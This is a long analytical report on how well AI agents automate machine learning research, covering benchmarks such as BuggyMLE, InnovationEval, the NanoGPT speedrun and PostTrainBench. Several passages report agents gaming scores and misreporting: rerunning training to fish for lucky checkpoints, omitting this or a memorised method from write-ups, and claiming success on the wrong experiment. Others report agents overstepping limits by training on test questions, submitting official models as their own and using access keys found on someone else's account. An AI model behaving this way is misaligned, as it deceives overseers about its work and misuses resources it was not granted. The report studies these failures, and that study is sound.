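Crashes are now a minor problem for good agents. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) sorts agents' final failures on machine learning tasks into six classes. Its untrained baseline models mostly got stuck making one useless edit after another until they ran out of attempts. Frontier models avoided these loops, and errors that stopped the program accounted for only a small share of failures. Frontier models often failed because their finished solution ran but scored below the baseline. In RECLAIM, too, installation failures were concentrated in the weaker agents.

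Silent faults are harder to test, because someone has to know where they are. *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) solves this by planting the faults. One agent explores a working machine learning project and introduces plausible faults anywhere from data loading to evaluation. The researchers then selectively undo the changes to establish which ones hurt performance. A second agent receives the damaged project and a command shell, but neither the original code nor a description of the faults. The researchers run its repaired version on a clean machine and check whether performance has recovered and whether a code review shows that the faults are gone. The review is needed because an agent could raise the score through an unrelated improvement and leave the faults in place.

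They applied this to 22 projects at four levels of difficulty, with 1, 5, 10 or about 50 bugs in each, and tested 14 models. The best solve rate fell from 95% at the easiest level to 9% at the hardest. In one project, based on a public machine learning competition, a single bug pushed the score below the median competitor's.

Much of the drop to 9% could be compounding, since an agent that fixed each bug 95% of the time, independently of the others, would fix all 50 only about 8% of the time. Fifty simultaneous bugs are unusual in a project that worked last week, but they are more plausible when a follower has just rewritten a method from a paper, because nobody has ever seen that code work. When there are many bugs, fixing one may hardly change the score, which leaves the agent without evidence that it is on the right track.

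Wu and colleagues also used eight public benchmarks to study what makes coding tasks hard in general. Difficulty depended most on the size and spread of the required fix, and less on the size of the project, so an agent can handle a huge codebase if the fault is in one place.

Models can also be trained to do this kind of debugging. The researchers generated broken versions of 200 further projects and used them to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, which then rivalled frontier models on their test. Its score on a standard test of general software repair rose from 24% to 33%. A follower could do the same, since anyone can break working code on purpose and use the original as the correct answer.

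### What agents do inside OpenAI

Everyday research, unlike a test with planted bugs, often has no known answer. OpenAI published the fullest figures on real work in November 2026. It estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

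Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, described the agents as good at watching tests but shaky at writing core code.

OpenAI had explained in September that it has an agent read the records of researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimate how long a person would need for the task, and judge whether the attempt succeeded. It leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain, which could inflate the agents' success rate if those sessions are more often failures. In the OpenAI figures up to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so the unaided success rate is a much stricter measure than whether an agent was useful.

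Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so the success rate can change even when the agents stay the same. If a team's agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference tasks, and the team delegates equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 52%. If the team learns from this and makes monitoring 70% of what it delegates, the rate rises to 63%. The rate can also fall if researchers come to trust their agents more and give them harder problems. OpenAI acknowledges that its mix of tasks changed between March and October, and it had already noted in September that agents were doing much more monitoring and technical help than in January. Better delegation alone probably doesn't explain a doubling in seven months, but the share that comes from better models is unknown.

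Researchers valued the agents but were also frustrated by them. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Interviewees nevertheless criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", meaning output that looks finished but is careless. Agents in RECLAIM had a similar problem, running a different experiment from the one requested and reporting success.

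The monitoring figure is the most relevant one for debugging. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., March 2026) noted that watching a large training run involves rules of thumb and interventions made on the spot, and that there was little data on how well AI could help. OpenAI has now supplied some data, but the 79% average does not separate routine checks from rare emergencies. Noticing a fault is also easier than deciding what to do about it while the run continues.

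Other firms describe a similar division of labour. The Rundown AI relays an Anthropic example in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses tasks that people outside the companies can inspect more easily. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's staff first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task. They then run a model on the tasks and fit a logistic curve that relates its chance of success to the human time on a logarithmic scale. The curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the time horizon (the human time at which the chance is one half) and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete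 80% of four-hour tasks and a third of 32-hour tasks.

The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a horizon of 27 hours may finish a task that takes a person 27 hours in much less time. It also cannot do half of everything that people do in 27 hours, because the tasks used to measure the horizon are mostly software work with results that a program can check.

The January version of METR's test (METR, 2026) had 228 tasks, of which only 31 took people eight hours or more. As models improved, there were too few hard tasks left to measure them, so Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended ones in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. On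 coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

Models did worse on tasks whose answers could not be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks that can't be checked automatically to remain difficult to establish.

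The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the estimated horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30, but beyond that, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

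OpenAI's internal figures imply a much shorter horizon than METR's. If agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon on that work is probably two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is wider still at 80% reliability. By extrapolating METR's scale, he estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for September's best model, 133 times the roughly 12 minutes he derives from OpenAI's data.

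The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from other benchmarks, not a METR measurement, so the factor of 133 deserves little weight. The tenfold gap is harder to dismiss. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, while a researcher's request may be vague, rely on things everyone in the office knows, or ask for something impossible. For a follower, METR's number is closer to what an agent can do on a well-defined problem, and OpenAI's is closer to what it can do in everyday research work.

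### Deciding what to run and when to stop

In RECLAIM, agents gave up with most of their GPU-hours unused. Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026), in *ComputeWise*, found agents making the opposite mistake. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 which of nine optimisers, the algorithms that update a model's parameters, a team should adopt. Each had to be fast enough and beat a baseline loss. The first half hour of training showed that eight of the nine could not pass. Opus still trained all nine to the end, using 50 runs, and reached the right answer in 19 hours, when a careful schedule would have taken four. The agent's text cost about $2 and the processors about $520.

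To make such tests affordable, the researchers built a simulated processor that replays recorded training runs, so an agent waits as long as it would on a real processor and sees the same results. Across nine tasks, eight models spent 52% of their processor time on necessary work and 22% on unnecessary work, and left the other 26% idle. The researchers chose tasks on which agents waste time, so these shares are not an estimate of waste in general. People waste computing too. Pakhomov and colleagues cite a 2019 study of a company's cluster in which successful jobs used 62% of their processor time after coming within 0.1% of their lowest loss.

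Asking agents to keep every processor busy did not help. The share of unneeded work rose from 21% to 26%, presumably because the easiest way to keep a processor busy is to run everything on the list. The researchers had more success with a harness that makes the agent first write a plan stating what each job is for and which early result would make it unnecessary. An ordinary program then starts and stops the jobs, calling the agent only when a result needs judging. The harness removed 82% of the extra time across five models, though the researchers had tuned it on the same nine tasks.

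The remaining waste came mostly from the plans. On one task, the agent had to decide which of three optimisers was best with 95% statistical confidence, and 24 of the 49 available runs were enough. Only 27 of 48 plans included a point for checking the results and possibly stopping early. On another task, every plan underestimated how long the slowest job would take, by a factor of 1.4 to 12. Software can enforce a stopping rule, but someone must first decide how much evidence is worth collecting.

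Agents that submit their jobs through a well-designed system can keep processors occupied. In a four-day project in *Athanor* (2026), a system for post-training research, GPUs spent less than 1% of their hours idle, waiting for an agent. Only 26 of 500 jobs failed, mostly because of errors in the agents' programs. The agents accounted for 9% of the $11,800 total cost, so better decisions about which jobs to run would save far more than cheaper agents.

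### Why feedback matters so much

Trial and error can replace an expert's intuition about where a bug lies only if feedback is fast and clear. If each test is slow or ambiguous, the agent has to identify the right cause early, which people learn to do through experience.

Developers improve models by rewarding attempts that pass an automatic check, so models get the most practice on work that software can score. Epoch AI found that progress had recently sped up on measures dominated by programming and mathematics, where such checks are easy. It found no speed-up on WeirdML, a test of machine learning code that allows a model only five attempts and no external tools, although the data were too limited to rule one out.

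OpenAI's figures do not fit this explanation perfectly. A programmer can measure within minutes whether inference code is fast and its output correct, yet agents succeed at only a quarter of that work. The changes may spread across many files, a feature that made repairs hard in the benchmarks Wu and colleagues studied. Quick feedback seems necessary for agents to do well, but they can still fail at large, interlocking changes.

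Agents can now carry out the small-batch test, gradient measurements, bisection and rerun in the worked diagnosis, and a follower can buy that ability by subscribing to a good model. People still add the most when a curve looks plausible but is wrong, or when someone has to decide whether the evidence is sufficient. The time each test takes also limits where the procedure is practical. Five bisection tests run in sequence take 50 minutes if the fault appears after ten minutes, but 15 days if it appears only after three days.

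## Finding methods that leaders have not published

The methods that would help a follower most may be unpublished, because the firms that found them have good commercial reasons to keep them secret. An agent would then have to rediscover these methods rather than reimplement them from a paper.

### How much leading laboratories keep back

In August 2026 an OpenAI researcher remarked that people at the leading laboratories hardly read conference papers any more, according to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (roughly, "OpenAI researcher: none of us read papers now"), a 2026 article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. The researcher was complaining about exaggeration and fabrication at the big machine learning conferences, which is a reason to distrust papers but doesn't show that OpenAI has something better. The article's commentary goes further, claiming that many important advances in language models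 no longer appear as papers, and that OpenAI's staff can ignore the literature because they have more computing, faster experiments and plenty of unpublished results. The article gives no examples of those results.

Some evidence supports the complaint about quality. SAI, a venture co-founded by a data scientist at the University of Chicago, tried to rerun the experiments in the 168 top-rated papers of ICML 2026. It completed 105 reproductions, and only eight confirmed more than 80% of a paper's claims. SAI put the median cost of rerunning one paper in full at about $8,900. RECLAIM cost far less, but it tested one small experiment per paper. A follower that relies on the literature therefore has to deal with unreliable papers as well as unpublished work.

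Spending gives a better idea of how much stays private. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent roughly $4.5 billion in 2024 on research computing other than final training runs, and outsiders have seen little of what it learned from that work. Many of the results are probably negative, such as a change that looked promising on small models but failed on large ones, and researchers seldom publish negative results even when they are not secret. All of this evidence is indirect, because nobody outside a company can count the methods it has not described.

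Some useful methods also begin in public. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* that the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small copy of GPT-2 as fast as possible, produced Muon, an optimiser that researchers later found helpful in training much larger models. A leader's unpublished method may therefore closely resemble something already in the literature, in which case an agent that knows the literature well might reach it by trying combinations of published ideas. This is unlikely to work if the method depends on an idea that nobody has published in any form.

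### Rediscovery by experiment

Agents search for unknown methods with a simple loop. The agent starts from a working training program, makes one change, trains a model briefly and measures the result. It builds on the change if the score improves and discards it otherwise. In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a bare version of this loop called autoresearch. A person writes a page of instructions, and the agent edits the code that trains a small language model. It trains the model for five minutes after each edit and checks the loss on text left out of the training data, so it can test about a hundred changes overnight.

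This kind of trial and error can substitute for experience, but how well it works depends on the measurement. A five-minute run can only reveal improvements that appear within five minutes on a small model. And because scores vary with the random seed, an agent that keeps every higher-scoring change will keep some that do nothing.

The search also tends to stay close to where it began. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Zaharia (2026) tried letting one agent work for longer, running several agents in parallel, and letting those agents build on one another's attempts. Progress levelled off each time. As its history grew, each agent kept returning to its own earlier attempts and made fewer and smaller edits, so a larger budget helped little. Periodically wiping the agents' memory and restarting from the best version so far improved results by up to 15% over parallel agents and up to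 39% over a single agent, across four tasks that included model training.

### InnovationEval

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether agents can find a valuable method that they have never read about. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, InnovationEval. The researchers chose a recent human-developed method and gave the problem it solves to models whose training data did not include the method's paper. The agents had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and interpret the results until they succeeded or gave up. They had no internet access, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours, about 31 times the largest allowance in RECLAIM.

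The hidden method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a way of post-training a model on its own mistakes. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model only a low score when it fails at a problem, while SDPO also gives it feedback on the failed attempt, such as a program's error message. The model predicts better what the answer should have contained when it sees this feedback. SDPO then trains it to make those better predictions without the feedback.

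OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had to beat a strong existing baseline, and Epoch compared their gains with SDPO's. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and a slower method can look better simply because the model has trained for longer. When Epoch compared scores at similar elapsed times and counted only the part of Sol's method that fell within the task, the figure fell to 15%. Even that part seems to have come from older methods that Sol already had access to.

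Fable 5 reported an improvement in its write-up, but its technique did not improve on the baseline. The agent had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. In its notes, it described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Sol had done the same and left it out of its write-up. Both agents described in detail mechanisms that had little effect, and barely mentioned the earlier work behind them. A follower without experts could easily have adopted either method.

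### Ideas and execution

Two of the models released while Epoch was finishing the study, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had more recent training data that probably included the SDPO paper. Both showed signs of having memorised its details, so their runs no longer tested whether a model could find a secret method. Astra scored highest of all the models by partly reimplementing SDPO. Its write-up did not mention the method, although it had searched the starting code for the word "SDPO". Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative results. It then presented a different change as its main contribution, though that change added little to its score. Neither model matched the original paper's results.

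Epoch also gave Fable 5, the model that had failed completely, the full text of the paper. That should have helped more than memory, which may be patchy, but Fable 5 still fell short of SDPO's published score.

Giving agents the paper did not close the gap, so Owen and Bye conclude that execution is a bottleneck as well as knowing the idea. Astra's higher score suggests that knowing the idea does help. A leak or a well-informed rumour about a leader's method therefore has some value to a follower, but the follower would still have to do most of the work of implementing it successfully.

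It is less clear how much of the shortfall is due to the agents themselves. In RECLAIM, which used far smaller experiments, agents also did much worse without the original code. Some of what looks like poor execution in InnovationEval may be due to details missing from the text, which would hold back people too. Telling the two apart would require giving a skilled human team the same text and 3,000 GPU-hours. The models that had memorised the paper were also newer and generally stronger, so comparing them with the other models doesn't isolate the effect of memorisation. The result also rests on one method, though Epoch plans to repeat the exercise with others. Fable 5.1's case is the easiest to interpret. It knew the method worked but dropped it after a few bad experiments, which shows a lack of judgement or patience that more detail about SDPO would not have fixed.

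### Hints about known improvements

In 2025, Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, had measured how much a description helps, with finer control over its level of detail. They used the history of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a model of 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible on one machine with eight H100 processors. In a year, entrants cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. They set 21 successive records, each with its own training program. In each of 19 tasks, an agent received the program behind one record and had to reach the speed of the next.

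The agent worked with no hint, or with one or more of three kinds: pseudocode (an outline of the program in semi-formal steps), a description in plain English, or a short text written like a paper. The score was the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovered,

share recovered = (t_old − t_agent) / (t_old − t_new),

where t_old and t_new are the training times of the old and new records and t_agent is the agent's. If the old record was ten minutes, the new one eight, and the agent got to nine, the share would be 50%.

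Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. With pseudocode, OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 40%, and with all three hints and the best search strategy it reached 46%. It recovered 16% to 26% with only the plain-English description and 12% to 25% with only the paper-like text. DeepSeek's R1 often did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes that broke the program. The hint closest to code helped most, so a departing employee who remembers the steps of an algorithm would be more useful to a follower than a conference talk about what the algorithm does.

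Agents also struggled with material that was new to them. One record used FlexAttention, a programming tool that was probably too recent for the models to know. When Zhao and colleagues supplied its documentation, the share of the improvement that o3-mini recovered fell from 10% to 6%. Agents had even more trouble building on their own work. Starting from the original program with every hint, o3-mini recovered about 60% of the first improvement. It then had to work from its own code, and recovered about 20% of the second and none of the third. A follower trying to reproduce years of a leader's unpublished improvements would face the same compounding losses.

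Those were 2025 models, and agents have since become much better at this kind of task. In August 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect ran a related experiment with 18 models and 153 runs. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* uses a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. The baseline program needed 3,290 steps to reach the target loss, and the best human entry had a claimed result of 2,600. The agents had the baseline program, a rulebook, a machine with eight H200 processors and several days, but no hints or internet access. To claim a record, an agent had to train its program eight times from random starts that it could not alter, and a fixed script then checked whether the average was good enough.

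Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, which closed 82% of the gap to the human record. This took almost nine days, and after the first 24 hours it had closed only about 41%. Claude Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.6 Sol 36%. Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after a day's work, or about eight percentage points, which is too little to explain Fable 5's lead over the other models.

None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning changes resembled techniques already in the literature, and almost every model found the same ones. The models differed in how well they ran the experiments. Weaker ones dropped an idea after a single bad run, or took a crash caused by their own bug as proof that the idea was wrong. Grok 4.5 lost one useful technique twice that way. Stronger ones retried failed ideas after the rest of the program had changed, because an idea that did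 nothing before might now help. When Fable 5 could no longer improve the program by changing one setting at a time, it started testing pairs of changes that made the program worse separately but better together.

The same model closed four-fifths of the gap on the speedrun and none of it in InnovationEval. The speedrun rewards many small improvements that add up, most of them variations on published work, and its scoring rules keep an agent from gaining by luck. SDPO was a single larger step that small adjustments were unlikely to add up to. People had also put a lot of effort into the speedrun and written about it, so an agent that finds a known technique "without hints" may be remembering it more than discovering it, even without internet access.

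An independent test on a smaller problem gives a similar ranking. The task is to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures, as quickly as possible. The best existing program needed 1.98 seconds. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Fable 5 beat that program, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Those two had to start from an older, slower program, and most of their changes were shallow. But on a harder version of the NanoGPT problem, the startup Intology found that agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress in about 2.7 days, so Fable 5's 82% shouldn't be taken as typical.

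### PostTrainBench

Post-training is a likely place for valuable secrets, since leaders describe it only in outline. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can post-train a model from scratch. An agent gets a small open-weight model that has only been pretrained, a benchmark to improve on, internet access and ten hours on one H100, but no starter code, training data or suggested settings. It may use any method, except that it may not train on the benchmark's test questions or swap in another model. The 28 tasks pair each of four models with each of seven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, programming, function calling (producing correctly formatted requests to other software), creative writing and health advice.

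The overall score is a weighted average. Each benchmark's weight is proportional to 1 / (official − base), where "base" is the model's score before post-training and "official" is the score of the developer's own post-trained version. Function calling, where the developers gained 83.5 points, therefore counts about a third as much as competition mathematics, where they gained 27.5.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short programs. It found a public dataset of coding exercises, filtered out anything that resembled the test questions, and began training on about 203,000 examples. The job was on course to take nearly 15 hours in a ten-hour contest, and it timed out after almost six hours with 38% done. With under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a run, and fixed a missing-file error that had stopped the evaluation. The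 model passed 28.7% of the test problems, up from none. A last run on 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%. The official versions of the four models average roughly twice that. A person who had done this before would have timed a few hundred steps before committing more than half the available time.

Scores have risen quickly. The first five rows below come from Rank and colleagues' paper, and the next three come from the August newsletter *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026).

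| Post-trained by | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (pretrained models as they are) | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, released September 2025 | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, released November 2025 | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Intology's harness | 44.7% |
| The models' own developers | 51.1% |

The harness alone added more than ten points to Opus 5's score. Researchers have built other harnesses for this test, including DataMaster, which keeps a branching record of attempts at preparing the data so that an agent can reuse what worked. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several of these and presents another method, which generates many practice tasks so that the model itself can learn the skill. More computing also helps. Intology ran a variant without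 the ten-hour limit, and with more than 4,000 GPU-hours its system scored 51.6%, enough to beat the official version of Qwen3-1.7B, one of the four base models. Clark guessed in August that agents would pass the developers' average on the standard test before the end of 2026.

An agent could pass it without recovering the developers' recipes, because the official models have to do everything tolerably well, from conversation to safety, while an agent in PostTrainBench trains a separate model for each benchmark. That explains how agents were already beating some official models in March. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's own version. Later results for a single base model, Qwen3-4B, are similarly uneven. In a table in *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reaches 93.5% on function calling, against 84% for the official version, but only 13.6%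 on creative writing, against 49.2%. A follower could use an agent today to make a model for one narrow job, but a follower trying to match a leader's general assistant would learn little about how the leader balanced those skills against one another.

Some agents also broke the rules by training on the test questions, downloading the official model and submitting it as their own, or using access keys they found to generate training data on someone else's account. A judge model checked for the first two violations, and any run it caught received the untrained model's score. A company using agents to search for methods would need a similar check, or it might mistake a copied answer for a discovery.

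### Questions without a score

In PostTrainBench and the speedrun, a program scores the agent's work, so the agent can always measure its progress. Much of a leader's unpublished knowledge is instead about which research questions to pursue or what a puzzling result means. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions like these. They gave agents the central question of each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers, and who had spent months on the same questions, judged the agents' work. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

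The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with a separate check on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol. They had six days, $3,000 of model use, processors for experiments and open access to the web. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. According to R&D World, the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Two papers is a very small sample, and authors may grade an agent harshly when it answers their question differently than they did. Still, the split between engineering and research is hard to attribute to the graders. The agents could build and run experiments, or they would have failed earlier.

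*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the study, uses Amdahl's law to explain why the split matters. If agents speed up a share p of a project by a factor s, the whole project speeds up by 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). If engineering takes half of a research project and agents do it a hundred times faster, the project goes only about twice as fast, because people still do the other half at their old speed. If engineering takes nine-tenths, the project goes about nine times as fast. Replicating a published result is mostly engineering, so a follower gains a lot from agents. Searching for an unknown method probably involves a larger share of work that agents don't speed up.

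### What a checkable target does

A target is most useful to an agent when the agent can test every guess easily and exactly. MirrorCode, another Epoch AI benchmark, comes close to this. The agent has to rebuild an existing program without its source code, but it can query the original as often as needed and compare the outputs. When the outputs differ, the agent knows that its version has a bug and which input triggers it. It doesn't need to understand why the original's programmers made their choices.

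The speedrun is a little further from the ideal, because each test takes a full training run and chance affects the result. Prime Intellect's eight-run rule made the results trustworthy but took eight times as much compute. InnovationEval also had a score, but the agents could raise it by repeating runs until they got a lucky result, and it didn't indicate what kind of idea was missing. A score 85% short of the target shows only that the agent should try something else. In the shadow evaluations, there was no score until the authors read the papers, so the agents could not tell a weak answer from a good one while they still had time to improve it.

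Unlike a pioneer, a follower can query a leader's model, as a MirrorCode agent queries a program, and aim for the leader's published benchmark results. This works best for finding methods that visibly change what the model can do. It works badly for methods that make training cheaper or more stable, because these leave little trace in the finished model and leaders rarely disclose what a run cost or how often it failed. A follower could rediscover half of such a method, see its costs fall and have no way to know that the other half existed.

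## Scaling up to a full training run

A follower that has copied or rediscovered a method has usually tested it on a small model for a few hours. The model it wants to release may have a hundred times as many parameters and train for months on thousands of processors. Some methods that work on small models fail at that scale, and a full-size run costs too much to repeat until it works.

### Why large runs fail in new ways

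Some settings depend on model size, most clearly the learning rate. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports that the best learning rate falls roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of active parameters, those the model uses for each token. The team found this by training small models at many learning rates. The largest of the six is a mixture of experts, which splits most layers into many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The smallest model has 0.88 billion active parameters and a peak learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁴. The largest has 23.6 billion, 27 times as many, so the rule predicts about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, and the team used 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. The smallest model's rate would have been almost six times too high.

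Designs that do well in small tests can also fail in larger ones. MiniMax once replaced ordinary attention in some layers with a form that needs less computation. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that this design seemed to match the ordinary one on standard benchmarks, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at questions that require several linked steps. For a later model, MiniMax tried another design that saves computation. It scored the same as ordinary attention on general knowledge and on finding items in texts of 32,000 tokens, but in texts of 128,000 tokens one retrieval score fell from 90 to 72, a drop that tests on shorter texts alone would have missed.

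Methods that agents discover can also be hard to transfer to larger models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes agents that worked on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the possible gain, compared with 23% for two human researchers, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Long runs also expose numerical problems. Storing numbers with few digits saves time, but some calculations need more precision. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which describes another mixture of experts, traces sudden jumps in the loss to one such calculation inside Muon, the optimiser that came out of the NanoGPT speedrun. It also reports that some experts had stopped contributing while the usual statistics looked healthy. In chemistry, *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports loss spikes after a move to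 a large dataset, with bigger batches and more steps, and the model did not recover by itself. The spikes also appeared on three kinds of processor, which ruled out faulty hardware. Moving a normalisation step and changing one optimiser setting fixed them.

Hardware faults are rare enough that small experiments seldom run into them. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that a job on about 32,000 processors was interrupted 2.3 times a day for every 1,000 servers, with hardware causing 78% of the interruptions. With eight processors to a server, that is about nine interruptions a day for the whole job. At the same rate, an experiment on one server would run for more than a year, on average, before its first interruption.

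A faulty processor can also return wrong numbers without interrupting the run or reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected such faults and saw both brief loss spikes and lasting damage to the parameters. On the 32,000-processor job, engineers often had to investigate such cases by hand, and they eventually wrote a tool that repeats identical training on individual servers and compares the results.

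Flawed data can stay hidden in short trials because a barely trained model produces nonsense whatever data it was trained on. The program that supplies the data can also have bugs. *No Second Run* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes training 801-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model. When training resumed with the work divided differently among the processors, the program no longer supplied the data in the original order. An experiment that finishes in an afternoon never needs resuming, so it can't reveal this bug.

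### A loss spike that kept coming back

The largest model in *K2-Horizon* has 375 billion total parameters, and the team trained it on 15.1 trillion tokens over 450,000 steps (parameter updates). They saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. Every half hour, a program checked the recent loss. If the loss had been too high for ten steps in a row, the program restarted the run from the last checkpoint before those steps.

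Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and spiked again in almost the same place. Of ten resumes, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked there or within the next four steps. Engineers then went back to step 196,000, and the replay passed the bad stretch without a spike. But the trouble returned near step 200,520, where the run restarted from one checkpoint more than forty times and got through only after a rollback to step 200,000.

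The replay from step 196,000 presumably used the same data at the same steps, so the data alone can't explain the spike. More likely, the model was already fragile when the later checkpoints were saved, although its loss still looked normal. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) supports this reading, reporting that skipping the batches that set off a spike only postpones the next failure by a few steps.

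The engineers had little warning of spikes. Gradient size helped predict a spike only in the last ten steps before it, and by then the rise may already have been part of the spike. The team's experience with its previous model did not carry over either. In *K2-V2* (2025), the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training, compared with between 43% and 67% in the new runs that held the learning rate at its peak. The team could have set the monitoring program to stop after a few failed restarts, but left it as it was so that an engineer would step in when a run got stuck at one step and decide how far to go back.

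### An imbalance that the average hid

A mixture-of-experts model wastes capacity if it sends most tokens to a few experts, so developers add a penalty for uneven use. Before the main run of 801-30B, Cai and colleagues trained two pilots, stopping them after 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. Agents scanning the internal metrics noticed that the first pilot spread its tokens suspiciously evenly. In the second pilot, layers 15 and 18 were badly unbalanced, although the figure for the whole model looked normal.

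The agents compared the timing of these anomalies with more than 130 versions of the training code and 106 kinds of setting. They narrowed the cause to a change in how the code calculated the penalty, combined with the way the optimiser updated some of the parameters. The team cut the penalty a hundredfold, lowered the learning rate by more than 80% and gave the router, which assigns tokens to experts, a different optimiser. For the main run, they also calculated the penalty over the whole batch instead of small pieces of it.

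The repair partly worked. After 3 trillion tokens, the imbalance measure for layer 15 was about 5 in the main run, compared with more than 14 in the second pilot. It then rose steeply until about 6 trillion tokens and stayed high, while benchmark gains faded. Because the team changed several things at once, nobody can tell which change helped, or whether the remaining imbalance caused the slowdown.

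Agents traced faults in the data by a similar search. Given only the word "deepseek", a pilot model produced what looked like a secret access key, followed by endless copies of a configuration file. Asked to recommend a dinner, the model instead wrote and answered a multiple-choice question about whether a sentence made sense. The agents wrote programs to look for these patterns in all 1,053 subsets of the training data, then inspected more than 30 processing stages to find where the bad text had got through. They found badly cleaned configuration files in the computer code and a batch of poorly filtered artificial questions.

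### How many trials a follower can afford

Agents make up for weak intuition by trying many things. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), an analysis of 1,338 attempts to post-train existing models, found that agents averaged almost four training runs and 14 evaluations per attempt. A follower training a model at full size can't rely on that much trial and error.

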